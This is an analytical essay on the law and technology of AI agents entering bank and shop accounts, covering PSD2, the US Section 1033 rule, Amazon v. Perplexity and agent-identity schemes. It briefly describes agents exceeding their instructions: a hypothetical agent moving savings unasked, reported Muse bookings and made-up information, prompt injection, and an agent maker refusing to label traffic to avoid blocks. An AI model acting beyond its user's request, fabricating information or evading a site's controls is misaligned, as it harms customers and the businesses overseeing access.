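Much of this would be familiar to anyone who worked on Mint. The customer still hands over a password that gives access to far more than the task requires, and the bank still struggles to tell software the customer has authorized from a thief. Software still logs in far more often than a person would. Banks again have security and commercial reasons to object, and they have again started restricting access before offering a full replacement.

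An agent can have some of the new features without the others. Muse chooses its own steps, but it runs on computers that Meta provides, so a bank with a complaint knows whom to contact. An open-source agent on a customer's laptop may have no operator except the customer. The table distinguishes both cases from older scrapers.

| | Aggregator's scraper | Agent in a company's cloud | Agent on the customer's device |
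|---|---|---|---|
| Who or what chooses each step | A developer, in advance | A language model, during the task | A language model, during the task |
| Effect of a redesigned bank page | The scraper often fails until an engineer repairs it | The agent can often adapt | The agent can often adapt |
| Where the bank sees traffic coming from | The aggregator's servers | The AI company's servers | The customer's own connection |
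| Whom the bank can contact | The aggregator | The AI company | Perhaps only the customer |

The difference in the first row affects what software might do with a shared password. A scraper's login gave it the power to move money, but its code usually contained no step for doing so. An agent has no fixed list of steps. Suppose a customer asks one to monitor her current account, and the bank's website shows an overdraft warning beside a button that transfers money from savings. A conventional scraper would ignore the button. An agent might press it, reasoning that she would want to avoid the fee. Even if she is pleased, the bank has processed a transfer that no person specifically requested, without any fault in the login or the software.

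This also makes the software harder to vet. A bank or aggregator could predict fairly well what a scraper would do the next day by examining its code or watching a few sessions. It is much harder to predict what an agent will do on Friday from watching it summarise transactions on Monday, because its user may ask for something else or somebody may have planted instructions in the page.

Some older defences work less well against an agent that runs on the customer's device. In 2015 a bank could slow down Mint by restricting traffic from a small number of servers. An agent on a laptop uses the customer's own internet connection, and possibly a browser in which she has already logged in, so it is harder for the bank to detect. Asking for a code as well as a password also helps less, because the customer may be there to enter it. But this arrangement solves one of the worst problems with early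 scraping, because no outside company needs to store millions of passwords and a thief would have to attack customers one at a time.

An AI agent may have no company behind it, which is the most awkward change for anyone hoping to reuse open banking's rules. FDX points out that the customer may both authorise the agent and be the only one responsible for its behaviour. Registration, contracts and supervision all depend on an organisation that receives the data and can answer for what happens next. JPMorgan could move Mint off passwords by signing an agreement with Intuit. When a customer installs an open-source agent herself, the bank has no such company to negotiate with, and she has probably never read the terms she is breaking.

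## Who decides whether outside software may enter an account?

The law can override a bank's ban on customers sharing their passwords. In the European Union, a customer can give a licensed company access to her payment account even if the bank objects. In the United States, Congress gave customers a right to their financial data in 2010, but banks, regulators and app makers still disagree about who may use that right on a customer's behalf. Outside finance, no general American statute gives customers the right to use outside software in their accounts with businesses such as shops or airlines. American courts have started with the narrower question of whether the software's maker breaks the law by entering an account without the company's permission.

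If a court finds that an agent may lawfully enter a website, the website's owner can still try to block it. The owner loses that choice only under a duty to admit the agent, such as the one PSD2 imposes on banks.

### Germany's ban on sharing login codes

Disputes over such terms predate AI agents. Sofort, a German payment company, let people pay online shops straight from their bank accounts. At checkout, the shopper entered her online banking PIN and a one-time transaction code. Sofort's software used them to log in to her bank, start a transfer and tell the shop that the money was coming. The banks' standard terms, which their associations had agreed through a joint committee, forbade customers to use these credentials with outside payment services.

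In 2016 the Bundeskartellamt, Germany's competition authority, decided that these terms broke German and European competition law. It accepted that banks had a legitimate interest in security but did not consider the ban a necessary part of a consistent security policy. It also found that the ban held back companies competing with the banks in online payments.

The banks that now forbid customers to share logins with AI agents give much the same reason. The German decision is a reason to ask whether a total ban protects customers better than a narrower rule would. The comparison is limited, though, because the German banks had written their terms together, and competition law treats an agreement among competitors much more strictly than one company's own policy. The American banks announced their restrictions on agents separately, and an authority challenging a single bank's policy would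 usually have to show that the bank had considerable market power.

The decision removed a contractual threat to Sofort's users, and Sofort continued to log in with their codes. It didn't require any bank to build anything.

### The customer's decision under PSD2

PSD2 went further and gave customers a right that banks must honor. Under Articles 66 and 67, anyone with a payment account accessible online may use a licensed provider to start payments from it or collect information about it. The provider needs the customer's explicit consent but not a contract with the bank.

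The absence of a contract matters because, if access depended on one, a bank could refuse to sign or spend a year negotiating, and the customer's right would cover only what the bank eventually agreed to. American aggregators had to negotiate such contracts one bank at a time.

Under Article 68, a bank may deny a provider access only for objectively justified and properly evidenced reasons related to unauthorised or fraudulent access by that provider. The bank must tell the customer, beforehand if possible, and report the incident to its national supervisor. It must restore access once the reason no longer applies. The bank therefore has to justify a refusal to a regulator, whereas in most other industries the excluded company has to find somebody to complain to.

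A licensed provider that replaced its scripts with an AI agent would probably keep this right, because the directive regulates the provider and its services, not how the software chooses its next step. A European bank that copied JPMorgan's temporary ban and applied it to licensed providers would be in a weak legal position, because a general worry that agents may misbehave isn't evidence of fraudulent access by a particular company.

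This is good for customers who want to use agents, but a bank might want to limit a newly released agent before anything has gone wrong, and the directive gives it little room to do so. The test in Article 68 mostly concerns what a provider has done or appears to be doing, which was reasonable for a payment app that repeated the same few steps every day. One remaining protection is that the customer normally has to authenticate herself to the bank for each payment, apart from some exemptions, so the right of entry does not include a right for software to move money unattended.

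The right also belongs to customers of licensed providers. An open-source agent running on someone's own laptop involves no provider, and the directive is unclear on whether the bank should treat the agent's access as the customer's own. A bank that blocked the agent would probably not breach Article 66 or 67.

PSD2 also covers only payment accounts. A customer's assistant can read her current account and start a payment from it, but she has no equivalent right to use the assistant with her pension provider. In 2023 the European Commission proposed a regulation on Financial Data Access (FIDA) to extend customer-authorised data sharing to mortgages, savings, investments, pensions and some kinds of insurance. FIDA would have covered only reading data, not making transactions. The Commission now plans to withdraw it, so Europe's clearest rule on who decides will still apply only to payment accounts.

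The largest online platforms are a partial exception. The EU's Digital Markets Act requires companies it designates as gatekeepers, including Amazon, to give users and third parties they authorise continuous access to the users' data. A European shopper could therefore let an outside service read her Amazon order history, but this right would not require Amazon to accept an order from that service.

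### The American right that nobody can yet use

Section 1033 of the Dodd-Frank Act requires a financial company to give a consumer the information it holds about her accounts when she asks for it. Her "agents, trustees, or representatives" may also ask, according to the statutory text quoted in Morrison Foerster's *On Reconsideration*. "Agents" here means people or companies with legal authority to act for someone, and Congress was presumably not thinking about software that shops and pays bills.

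Under the CFPB's 2024 rule, a budgeting app or an aggregator counted as a customer's "representative" if it obtained her express consent and certified that it would follow the rule's limits on handling her data. The bank could refuse access because of risk, but the refusal had to be reasonable, relate to a specific risk and follow a consistently applied policy. American banks therefore had somewhat more discretion than European banks have under PSD2, since they could refuse access over poor data security before any fraud had occurred.

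Forcht Bank, in Kentucky, and two banking trade groups sued the CFPB on 22 October 2024, the day it issued the rule. They mainly argued that Congress had given customers access to their own information but had not authorised the bureau to build a system for sharing it with other companies. After the change of administration, the CFPB first sided with the banks and then asked the court to pause the case while it wrote a new rule. In October 2025 the court barred the bureau from enforcing the old rule in the meantime.

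The CFPB's *Personal Financial Data Rights Reconsideration* (2025), a notice published that August, invited comments on four issues, beginning with who can request data as a consumer's "representative". One option was to limit the term to people and companies with a legal duty to act in the consumer's best interest, as the law firm DLA Piper (2025) explained. The other was to keep it open to companies without that duty.

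The wording supports either reading. Agents and trustees both owe duties of loyalty to the people they act for, which suggests that Congress had a similar relationship in mind for representatives. But if every representative must owe those duties, "representative" adds little to "agent" and "trustee." In practice, requiring a duty of loyalty would exclude most of the companies that use open banking today unless they changed their terms, because few budgeting apps promise to put the customer's interests ahead of their own.

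The case for a duty of loyalty is stronger for AI agents. An assistant that chooses a savings account or an insurer has many more chances to favour its maker than a budgeting app that copies transactions, and its maker may earn a commission on some of the choices. A duty to act in the customer's interest would address that problem directly. But if the duty were a condition of access, banks could refuse access by questioning whether a company really owed it. A separate obligation on AI companies that give financial help would protect customers without giving banks that reason to refuse.

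The CFPB had hoped to finish the new rule by the end of 2025, according to American Banker's *CFPB revamps 1033 open banking rule with new focus on fees*, but its proposal reached the White House only in August 2026. White House reviews ordinarily take up to 90 days, with publication and public comment afterwards, according to Consumer Finance Monitor. On 14 August, *CFPB's open-banking plan likely to ignite new legal battle* (Berry, 2026) still described the rule as forthcoming. Experts expected either banks or financial technology companies to sue, depending mainly on how the rule treated fees. Outsiders could not yet tell whether the proposal mentioned AI agents, and none of the four issues in the 2025 notice was specifically about them.

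The dispute over representatives is about who may read account data. If a new rule left out payments, as the 2024 version did, even a generous one might not help much with agents that act.

### Amazon and Perplexity

Shops have no equivalent of either regime. The leading American case about them concerns Comet, a web browser made by Perplexity, which has an optional AI agent called the Assistant. Suppose a user asks the Assistant to find batteries on Amazon. Drawing on the account by the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the process runs roughly like this:

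1. The browser on her computer requests a page from Amazon and displays it.
2. The Assistant takes a screenshot and sends it, with her instructions, to Perplexity's servers.
3. Those servers send back an operation to perform on the page, such as pressing a button.
4. The Assistant performs it, and her browser sends the resulting request to Amazon.

Perplexity's servers direct the visit but never contact Amazon's, and the case came to depend on this detail.

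Amazon had told Perplexity before Comet's release that Perplexity's AI products could not use the store, according to another law firm, Ropes & Gray. Perplexity declined to label the Assistant's requests so that Amazon could recognise and block them. Amazon tried technical blocks and a cease-and-desist letter, then sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking, and a similar Californian statute.

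On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies while a case continues, though she thought it a close question. She found that Comet had entered accounts with the users' permission but without Amazon's, and treated the two permissions as separate legal requirements, as PYMNTS's *Perplexity Asks Federal Court to Lift Amazon Shopping Agent Ban* reported. Her order barred Perplexity from using AI agents in the protected parts of Amazon's site and required it to destroy the data it had obtained there, according to eWeek's *Amazon Wins Injunction Against Perplexity Over Comet Browser Access*.

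She relied mainly on *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, a 2016 decision by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Power Ventures ran a website that combined people's contacts and messages from several social networks. Users gave it permission to enter their Facebook accounts, and it used some of those accounts to send promotional messages. Facebook sent a cease-and-desist letter and blocked Power's internet addresses, but Power switched to new ones and continued. The court held that after the letter, the users' permission was no longer enough to authorize Power's access.

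The court explained this with an analogy. A woman lends a friend the key to her safe deposit box, and he arrives at the bank carrying a shotgun. The bank may throw him out and ban him from returning, even though he has the key and her permission to use it, because he needs her permission to open the box and the bank's permission to enter the building.

The analogy is persuasive largely because the friend is carrying a shotgun. Most people would think less of a bank that turned the friend away because it hoped to sell the customer something when she came in herself. *Power Ventures* didn't distinguish between safety and commercial motives, and under its reasoning a clear letter from the company was enough to bar access.

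### The user as the one who enters

The Ninth Circuit paused Judge Chesney's order within days. Bloomberg Law's *Perplexity’s Bid for AI Bot Access to Amazon Raises Eyebrows* (2026) reports that at the June hearing, the judges challenged the argument that agents gain authorised access through their users. They still ruled for Perplexity on 4 August, but on a different ground.

The CFAA punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation. The judges took "access" to mean entering a computer system, and "whoever" to mean a person or an organisation. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) quotes their view that the Assistant, however advanced, "is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". Either Perplexity or the user must therefore have entered Amazon's servers. Perplexity received screenshots and sent instructions, but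 the judges did not think this amounted to entering, so it was the user who had entered, with the Assistant's help.

The judges had to address *Power Ventures*, which binds later panels of the same court. They noted that Power's own systems had caused messages to go out on Facebook, and that the court in that case had largely assumed there was access and focused on whether it was authorised. They found a closer comparison in a case about BrandTotal, whose browser extension collected data that Facebook had already sent to the user's computer. The Assistant was more active than that extension, but it also involved no direct contact between its maker's servers and the website's.

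The court also worried that Amazon's reading of the CFAA, which is a criminal law as well as a ground for lawsuits, might expose users to prosecution for helping Perplexity gain access. American courts are supposed to choose the milder reading of an ambiguous criminal statute. As evidence of harm, Amazon argued that the Assistant might miss the best price or product, and it also raised security concerns. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA*, the judges considered the first argument weak and abstract and the security concerns unconvincing.

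Amazon asked a larger panel of 11 judges to rehear the case. MediaPost's *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban* describes the petition's best argument, which concerns a user who says "order paper towels" without naming a shop. Perplexity's software chooses Amazon, presents the user's stored login details and clicks through the secure pages. Amazon argued that such a user had never chosen to visit its store, so she could hardly be the one who accessed it.

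*Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (MediaPost, 2026) reported that the court refused Amazon's bid on 10 September, but the argument will probably return. When a user names the shop and the product, the agent is naturally seen as her tool. That description fits less well when she gives the agent a goal, such as setting up a business, and it visits forty websites over a week. A person can be responsible for what her tool does without having chosen each step, but the CFAA requires intentional access, and she may not know which sites the agent has entered.

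More importantly, the judges never decided whether a customer's permission is enough. They held that Perplexity had not entered, so they didn't need to ask whether it had permission. Under *Power Ventures*, a company that does enter still needs the website's agreement once the website has clearly refused it access.

### What the ruling leaves open

The ruling gives much stronger protection to an agent that works through the user's own computer than to one that runs on its maker's servers. Meta's Muse runs on Meta's computers, so Meta's systems may well contact the shop directly. Cooley and Ropes & Gray both warn that such contact could change the result.

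This gives AI companies an odd incentive to run the agent on the customer's device, where websites have the most difficulty recognising it, because doing so can reduce their legal risk. Perplexity won even though it refused to label its requests. A law meant to encourage sanctioned channels would instead give the better legal position to agents that identify themselves.

The court also observed in a footnote that Amazon could still use contract law to regulate access, through its terms of service. Such terms can be a powerful alternative to the CFAA. Ropes & Gray notes that LinkedIn failed to stop the data company hiQ under the CFAA, because hiQ was copying public pages, but later won on its user agreement. The case ended with $500,000 in damages and a permanent injunction against hiQ.

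On 20 September Amazon began blocking Muse, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the service. Users saw a notice that an unauthorised agent violated the Conditions of Use, "to which our customers have agreed". The next day Amazon filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of having misled the appeals court. According to Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, both steps rely on contract law instead of hacking law.

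The customer signed the contract, so if she is also the one who enters the account, as the Ninth Circuit held, she is the obvious person to blame for a breach. In comments added to McCarthy's article, the law professor Eric Goldman asks whether Amazon could now bring claims against Perplexity's users. Large shops rarely sue their customers, and closing an account is simpler. But for a customer with years of orders and digital purchases in the account, closure could be a heavier penalty than a small claim for damages. Amazon could also try to hold Perplexity responsible, for example for encouraging users to break their agreements.

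Other claims remain possible, including trespass to chattels, an old action for interfering with someone's movable property, which American website owners have adapted to protect their servers. Wilson Sonsini also mentions tortious interference and the federal ban on circumventing technical protection measures. Goldman points to a 2007 case in which Ticketmaster beat RMG, whose software helped brokers buy up concert tickets, on several legal theories. He suggests that courts may look closely at how much an agent's maker helps its users and, at some undefined point, treat the maker as the one acting.

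The decision does not require shops to let agents in, so Amazon can keep blocking them. Rijo's (2026) claim in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* that no statute lets retailers bar agent traffic is accurate only for the two computer crime laws, and only for agents built like Comet. The ruling also concerned a temporary order and rested on limited evidence, and courts outside the western states need not follow it.

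The table compares the position of three customers who want an agent to act for them.

| | EU payment account | US bank account | US shop account |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the customer can insist on | Reading and payments, through a licensed provider | Reading, if a rule under Section 1033 takes effect | Nothing, as a rule |
| When the company may refuse | When it has evidence of unauthorised or fraudulent access by the provider | Under the 2024 rule, for a specific risk. For now, largely as it chooses | Largely as it chooses |
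| What a refusal sets in motion | A report to the supervisor | Negotiation | Attempts to get round the block, or a lawsuit |

### The case for a right to delegate

Some scholars would start from the simpler principle that people should generally be able to do through a helper whatever they may do themselves. The law already accepts much of this offline. Someone with a valid power of attorney can run a relative's bank account, and many American states penalise a bank that refuses the document without good reason. The bank may still refuse if, for example, it believes in good faith that the document is invalid. These laws have worked without giving banks a general veto over whom their customers appoint.

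Orin Kerr, a law professor, applied a similar idea to computers in *Norms of Computer Trespass* (2016). He argued that someone who uses another person's account with permission should count as authorised only when acting as the account holder's agent, not for their own purposes. By that test, an assistant that pays the account holder's electricity bill is authorised. Power Ventures would have a harder time defending the promotional messages it sent from its users' accounts.

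Competition is another reason not to leave the decision entirely to the company that runs the account. In *Digital Market Perfection* (2019), Rory Van Loo argued that automated assistants could help people find and switch to better deals, and that sellers could harm consumers by obstructing those assistants. The companies with the most to lose from easy switching are often the ones that control the login page. Banks worry about losing idle deposits, but that is a bad reason to keep agents out, since customers have good reason to want an agent that moves idle money to a better account. Amazon says that agents bypass the personalisation built into its shopping pages. According to Yona's *Legal Fight Between Amazon and Perplexity Could Shape AI Agent Shoppers*, Perplexity replies that Amazon's real concern is advertising, which Amazon disputes.

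Almost nobody proposes an unconditional right to let outside software into an account. The ACCESS Act, which three US senators introduced in 2019 but Congress didn't pass, shows what a conditional right might look like. It would have let users of very large communications platforms appoint an outside company to manage their accounts on the same terms as the users themselves. The company would have had to register with the Federal Trade Commission and protect the user's data, and the platform could have cut it off for facilitating fraud or malicious activity.

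A rule for AI agents could borrow most of PSD2's conditions and apply them to more kinds of account. The agent could do only what the customer is entitled to do and has asked it to do. An identifiable party would be responsible for the agent, and the customer could withdraw permission at any time. The company holding the account could refuse access if it had evidence of a specific danger.

### Objections to a general right

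Security is the objection companies raise most often, and it is a serious one. By consenting, a customer shows that she trusts an agent, but she can't inspect its code to find out whether it deserves that trust. In its petition for a rehearing, Amazon wrote of "potentially destructive AI agents" entering secure systems. A company that must admit every agent its customers choose will admit some harmful ones, and may not identify them until they have done damage.

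A common argument against letting account providers refuse agents is that the agents will go back to using the customer's password. The history of scraping supports this argument for reading data, but there is less evidence for actions. Outside providers do start payments under PSD2, the EU's payment services directive, but they hold licences and the customer normally approves each payment. Their record therefore supports letting agents act only under the same two conditions. The evidence is consistent with a right of access that begins with reading data and extends to actions the customer confirms.

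The investment objection is that companies will build less if they have to share what they build. The US Supreme Court warned in *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004) that forcing a firm to share the source of its advantage may weaken the incentive to invest. A shop's pages earn money from people looking at them, and an agent does not browse the way a person does. EMARKETER's *AI shopping agents may be harder to shut out of ecommerce sites* reports Amazon's argument that AI traffic forces it to filter out false ad views before it charges advertisers.

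European banks kept improving their own websites after PSD2 because their customers still used them. They put less effort into the interface for third parties, where a duty to share is most likely to have that effect. This is a reason to supervise that interface, but only a weak reason to abandon the right of access. The comparison with banks is somewhat weaker for shops that depend on advertising, because an agent that ignores sponsored products directly reduces their revenue, whereas an agent that reads a balance doesn't reduce a bank's deposits. A general right of access would probably have to let these shops recover some of that revenue, or exempt them.

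The last objection is about property. Amazon says it should decide which companies do business through its servers because it owns them. Its spokesperson compared Muse to a food delivery app, saying such apps should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. An American company might add a constitutional argument based on *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), in which the Supreme Court held that California had taken farmers' property by requiring them to admit union organisers to their land. It is uncertain whether that reasoning extends to a website that already admits millions of customers, because the court distinguished businesses that are open to the public.

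The restaurant comparison is fair for a shop's catalogue, but it fits an account less well. A bank account holds the customer's money, and an email account holds her messages. The company owns the servers, but it keeps these things for her and has already agreed to give her access. The question is whether it may also forbid her to use outside software to reach them. Its case for doing so is weaker when she can't easily switch to another company.

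This suggests a narrower right than the general principle does. The case for it is strongest for accounts that hold a customer's own money, records or messages and are hard to leave, such as those with banks, pension providers and email services. If a shop turns away a customer's agent, she usually loses some convenience, but she can buy paper towels from a competitor. The law could still follow the German decision and stop a large shop from closing her account merely because she used an agent that identified itself. The shop could still block the agent.

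## How does a bank know who is asking for access?

A European bank recognises an outside company by a digital certificate that ties the company to its licence. An American bank relies on contracts, either with the company itself or with an aggregator that has vetted it. Both methods can work for an AI agent that a company runs, but not directly for one that a customer installs on her own laptop, because there is no company to hold the licence or sign the contract.

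### From licence to certificate

Take a company that wants to offer a budgeting app in the EU and connect to banks itself.

1. It applies to the financial supervisor in its home country, which examines its business plan and security arrangements and checks that it has the required insurance.
2. The supervisor enters it in a public register with an authorisation number.
3. The company obtains a certificate from a trust service provider, a business that EU law approves to vouch for identities online. The provider must check the company's details before issuing it.
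4. When the app requests data, its software presents the certificate. The bank's systems check that the certificate is genuine, still valid and suitable for this kind of request, and that the customer has given permission. Then they answer.

Under Article 34 of *Common and Secure Open Standards of Communication*, the registration number in the certificate is the company's authorisation number from the public register. The certificate also contains the company's role, such as "account information" for reading accounts or "payment initiation" for starting payments. If a company that is only allowed to read accounts sends a payment instruction, the bank can refuse it automatically.

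*Opinion of the European Banking Authority on the use of eIDAS certificates* (2018) describes two kinds of certificate. One secures the connection and proves to the bank who is at the other end. The other, an electronic seal, signs the data, so the bank can later show a court who sent an instruction and that nobody has altered it. The bank chooses which to require, and the EBA recommended using both. The seal matters most for payments, because without it a bank could know who sent a disputed instruction but be unable to prove it.

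Certificates also work where a bank lets third parties use its ordinary customer website. The bank asks the third parties for certificates, and customers log in as before. Europe therefore already has a way for software to identify itself on web pages built for people.

One weakness is that a certificate can remain valid after a company loses its licence. Companies raised this with the EBA, but they also worried that the service would slow down if banks checked every company's status themselves. The EBA's procedure makes the company responsible for cancelling its own certificate, but a company that has just lost its licence may not do so. If nobody reports a cancellation, the supervisor may ask the trust service provider to revoke the certificate. The EBA's *List of email addresses of the national competent authorities* (2022), which supports this procedure, gives no address for Cyprus, Czechia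 or Denmark.

Banks also find it harder to identify companies that rely on another company's licence. A licensed app may hire technical providers to connect to banks. The EBA wanted supervisors to encourage a separate certificate for each provider, so that cancelling one would leave the others valid. The licensed company remains fully liable for what its providers do. A small app can also operate without a licence by having a licensed aggregator collect the data and pass it on. The bank then sees the aggregator's certificate and may learn nothing about the app.

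### Vetting by contract in the United States

The United States has no equivalent licence for reading bank data and no public register of companies that may do it. A bank typically signs an agreement with an aggregator and issues it credentials for the API. According to FDX, anyone who presents valid credentials is either the company they were issued to or a tool acting for it. The aggregator vets the apps that want to connect through it and passes the bank's conditions on to them in its own contracts.

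This arrangement is more flexible than a licence. A bank can ask how an app stores data or whether the app sends any to an outside AI model. The bank can also add a clause about agents as soon as the other side agrees, whereas changing an EU directive takes years.

However, no public authority has to approve the app before it receives a customer's data. An app that one aggregator rejects can try another, and banks have no register where they could look up the rejection. The bank also depends on the diligence of an aggregator that earns money from the apps it approves.

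AI adds more companies to the chain. At FDX's July webinar, a panellist from a large bank proposed "downstream agent risk management", which would extend banks' existing checks on companies that receive data through others. FDX said this may be one of the harder problems, because data now passes through several companies' systems before the user gets an answer.

### Three layers of identity

FDX divides an agent's identity into at least three layers:

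- **The agent itself:** which application is acting, who operates it and under what terms.
- **The model:** which AI system chooses its steps.
- **The customer:** the person, or possibly another agent, for whom it acts.

Most current methods identify at most one of the operator, the customer and the model. A European certificate identifies the operator. A password indicates who the customer is, though not reliably. Neither shows which model is making the choices.

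A growing number of vendors sell "Know Your Agent" checks, named after the "know your customer" checks that banks carry out on people. FDX finds that these mostly verify the agent and do less to link it to the person who authorised it. Banks need that link most, because a reputable agent could still request access that the account holder never asked for.

### A token with two names

An access token can identify both the customer and the agent. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, contrasts this with impersonation, where the agent appears to be the user. Under impersonation, the bank's records may show that the customer downloaded five years of statements when her agent did.

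A simplified token for an assistant that reads her current account might contain these fields:

| Field | Example | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| `iss` | Her bank's login service | Who issued the token |
| `sub` | Customer 4821 | Whose authority the agent is using |
| `act` | Assistant 17, operated by Example AI | Which agent is acting |
| `scope` | Read current-account transactions | What the agent may do |
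| `exp` | Noon on 31 March | When the permission ends |

An ordinary open banking connection already links a customer to a company, so the main addition is the `act` field. It lets the bank distinguish Example AI's assistant from, say, the script the same company runs every night to update budgets.

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes dividing this information among three tokens. One identifies the user and another describes the agent, perhaps including its known limitations. The user signs the third, a delegation token, which refers to the other two and states what the agent may do. A service can check that all three belong together before it grants access. The design covers agents that run on a user's own machine as well as those that a vendor hosts.

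How far a bank can trust such a token depends on what the issuer checked before issuing it. South describes an automatic registration process that let any software obtain credentials without a link to a real developer or organisation. The process was used with a common protocol for connecting AI models to outside tools. A bank could use these credentials to tell one program from another, but it would not know whom to contact if something went wrong.

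### Signed visits to a website

Tokens suit APIs, but for agents that use ordinary websites, the most prominent proposal is Web Bot Auth, in which a bot adds a cryptographic signature to its web requests.

Suppose Example AI runs agents that browse the web. It keeps a private key secret and publishes a matching public key. When an agent requests a page, it signs parts of the request with the private key, and the website checks the signature with the public key. A valid signature shows that the request came from someone who holds Example AI's private key, whatever internet address it came from. Blocking by address, as banks did with Mint, can't establish that.

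South calls the method a "passport for agents", but it identifies the company that runs the agent, not the person using it. A thief could open an account with Example AI and give its agent a stolen bank password, and the agent's request to the bank would carry a valid signature. The bank would still have to check that the customer had authorised the access, ideally with a token instead of her password.

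The signature would give a bank a reliable way to admit agents from companies it has accepted while it challenges other automated visitors. South worries that without such signatures, websites may block well-behaved agents along with malicious bots, but also that the web could divide into one part for identified agents and another for everyone else.

### Good credentials and bad conduct

An agent can misbehave even when the bank knows its identity. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) points out that the same model can respond differently to the same input. Prompt injection can also alter an agent's behaviour without changing its credentials. The bank could then correctly identify both the agent and the customer and still process a payment she never wanted.

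A bank can identify an agent's operator without knowing whether the user asked for what the agent is doing. Meta is easy to identify, but according to PYMNTS's *Meta Staffers Say Muse AI Agent Made Unauthorized Booking* (2026), its own employees told the company that its Muse agent had taken actions they did not request and given them made-up information. These reports don't show how often this happens, but better credentials would not have prevented it.

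A licence has never guaranteed good conduct, though supervisors could rely on it more when the licensed software was predictable. An agent's identity works more like a car's number plate. It helps people find out who was responsible and may encourage more care, but other controls have to limit the damage.

### Do agents need signals of their own?

Companies that responded to FDX's call for input broadly agreed on the problems that agents raise but disagreed about whether banks need new signals to identify agents. Some thought new signals would help trace which agent had acted, or who operated it, and so correct mistakes. Others thought existing contracts, registration and risk checks already do this well, including for companies that operate agents. In FDX's summary of their view, agents have "no independent standing". What matters is the company operating the agent, because an agent can't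 sign a contract or pay compensation.

The case for contracts is strong when a company hosts the assistant. Suppose a customer connects an assistant through her bank's API and later disputes a $400 transfer. The bank knows which company sent the instruction, and their contract lets the bank require the company to produce its records. A label showing that an agent was involved would save some time, but the bank could find that out without it.

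Contracts are less useful while the transfer is in progress. If the company's agent and its nightly script share credentials, the bank can't ask the customer to confirm only the agent's payments. If the agent malfunctions, the bank may have to cut off the script as well, which would stop thousands of people's budgets from updating.

A company could use separate credentials for its agent, just as a licensed app can, under the EBA's advice, have a separate certificate for each technical provider. The company would remain responsible for both sets, and the bank could suspend one without affecting the other. This would give the first group most of the traceability it wants without treating the agent as a legal person.

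Identifying the underlying model in every request seems less worthwhile. An operator may change models often, and a bank would usually have to take the operator's word for which one it was using. It would probably be enough for the operator to keep a record of the models it uses and warn banks when a model they rely on turns out to have a serious flaw.

### An agent on a customer's laptop

Neither side has a complete answer for open-source software that a customer runs herself. FDX's *Agentic AI & Open Finance* (2026) uses OpenClaw as its example. The customer sends it messages through WhatsApp, it controls a browser with a separate automation tool, and it can use an open-source model or one from a company such as Google or OpenAI. Several organisations have supplied parts, but none has agreed to take responsibility for what the finished agent does at her bank.

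The argument from contracts fails here, unless it means the customer's own contract with the bank, which she is probably breaking.

A signature doesn't solve the problem either. The developers can't put a secret key in software that anybody can download, because anybody could then copy the key. The customer could create her own key, which would let the bank recognise her agent when it returned. But she could rewrite the agent completely and keep the same key. The bank would know that the request was signed with her key, and would know almost nothing about the software that signed it.

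A more promising approach is for the laptop agent to connect through a company the bank already knows. FDX lists Era and Truthifi among the tools that link AI systems to financial APIs. The bank deals with the intermediary, and the agent never needs the customer's password. The intermediary still can't vouch for what the agent will do with the data, which is the same weakness as when an app works behind an aggregator's licence. This is probably acceptable for reading accounts. For payments, the intermediary would have to answer for software it neither wrote nor runs, and it may well refuse.

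Alternatively, the bank could let the customer register the agent herself. She would log in, pass the same checks as for other high-risk changes to her account, and receive a token for that agent alone. The token would identify her as the person who authorised the agent and runs it. It would not show that the software was safe, but the bank could limit the token to reading account data or making small payments, and could cancel it without changing her password. Registration would need particularly good security, since a thief who got through it could give his own software continuing access.

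### Why would an agent identify itself?

All of this depends on agents identifying themselves, but doing so now may make them easier to block. Perplexity declined to label its assistant's requests to Amazon, and a developer whose users want to reach JPMorgan has a similar incentive to leave its agent's requests unlabeled.

*Delegation Rights* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) proposes certifying agents that meet standards such as explicit authorisation by the user, auditable records and compliance with rate limits. A company could not refuse a certified agent merely for being automated, but it could still exclude uncertified ones. In the paper's economic model, letting companies exclude any agent discourages investment in useful agents, while guaranteeing entry to every agent leaves agent companies with too little reason to prevent harm to others. Certification is meant to reduce both problems.

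Their simulations are illustrative and don't measure any real market, but the basic point about incentives is convincing. The difficulty is deciding what to certify. An agent could pass a test of its behaviour in March and act differently in April because its operator changed the model. A certifier can more easily check whether the operator keeps records, respects rate limits and stops when the customer withdraws permission. Most of Zhang and Xu's requirements are of this kind, so their certificate is closer to an open banking licence than to a guarantee of good behaviour.

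### A separate list at every bank

If each bank decided which agents to approve, an AI company might have to apply to thousands of them. With 9,000 American banks and credit unions and only 50 agent companies, there could be 450,000 reviews. Large banks and large AI companies would probably manage, but a small credit union might approve only the two or three best-known agents, and a new developer might never reach most of the market.

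Sean Estrada of Stripe warned at the FDX webinar that separate "trusted agent registries" could work badly at scale and give customers worse service. Stripe would gain from a simpler system, but panellists from the US standards agency NIST and the FIDO Alliance, an industry body for secure login, also warned that fragmentation would slow everyone down. Customers can already see early signs of this fragmentation in the differences between banks that Yang described.

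The products for verifying agents are fragmented too. Otsuka and colleagues found that they use incompatible credential formats and rely on different authorities to vouch for an agent. PYMNTS's *Meta and Sierra Build Standard for How Personal Agents Interact With Businesses* (2026) reported that Meta, Shopify, Stripe, Walmart and others were developing an open standard, but none of the companies it named was a large bank.

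A common format would reduce the technical work by letting an agent company present the same credential everywhere, but the company could still need nine thousand approvals. Europe avoided this by having one supervisor examine a company and requiring banks across the EU to accept the result. American aggregators do something similar privately when they review an app once and let it connect to many banks.

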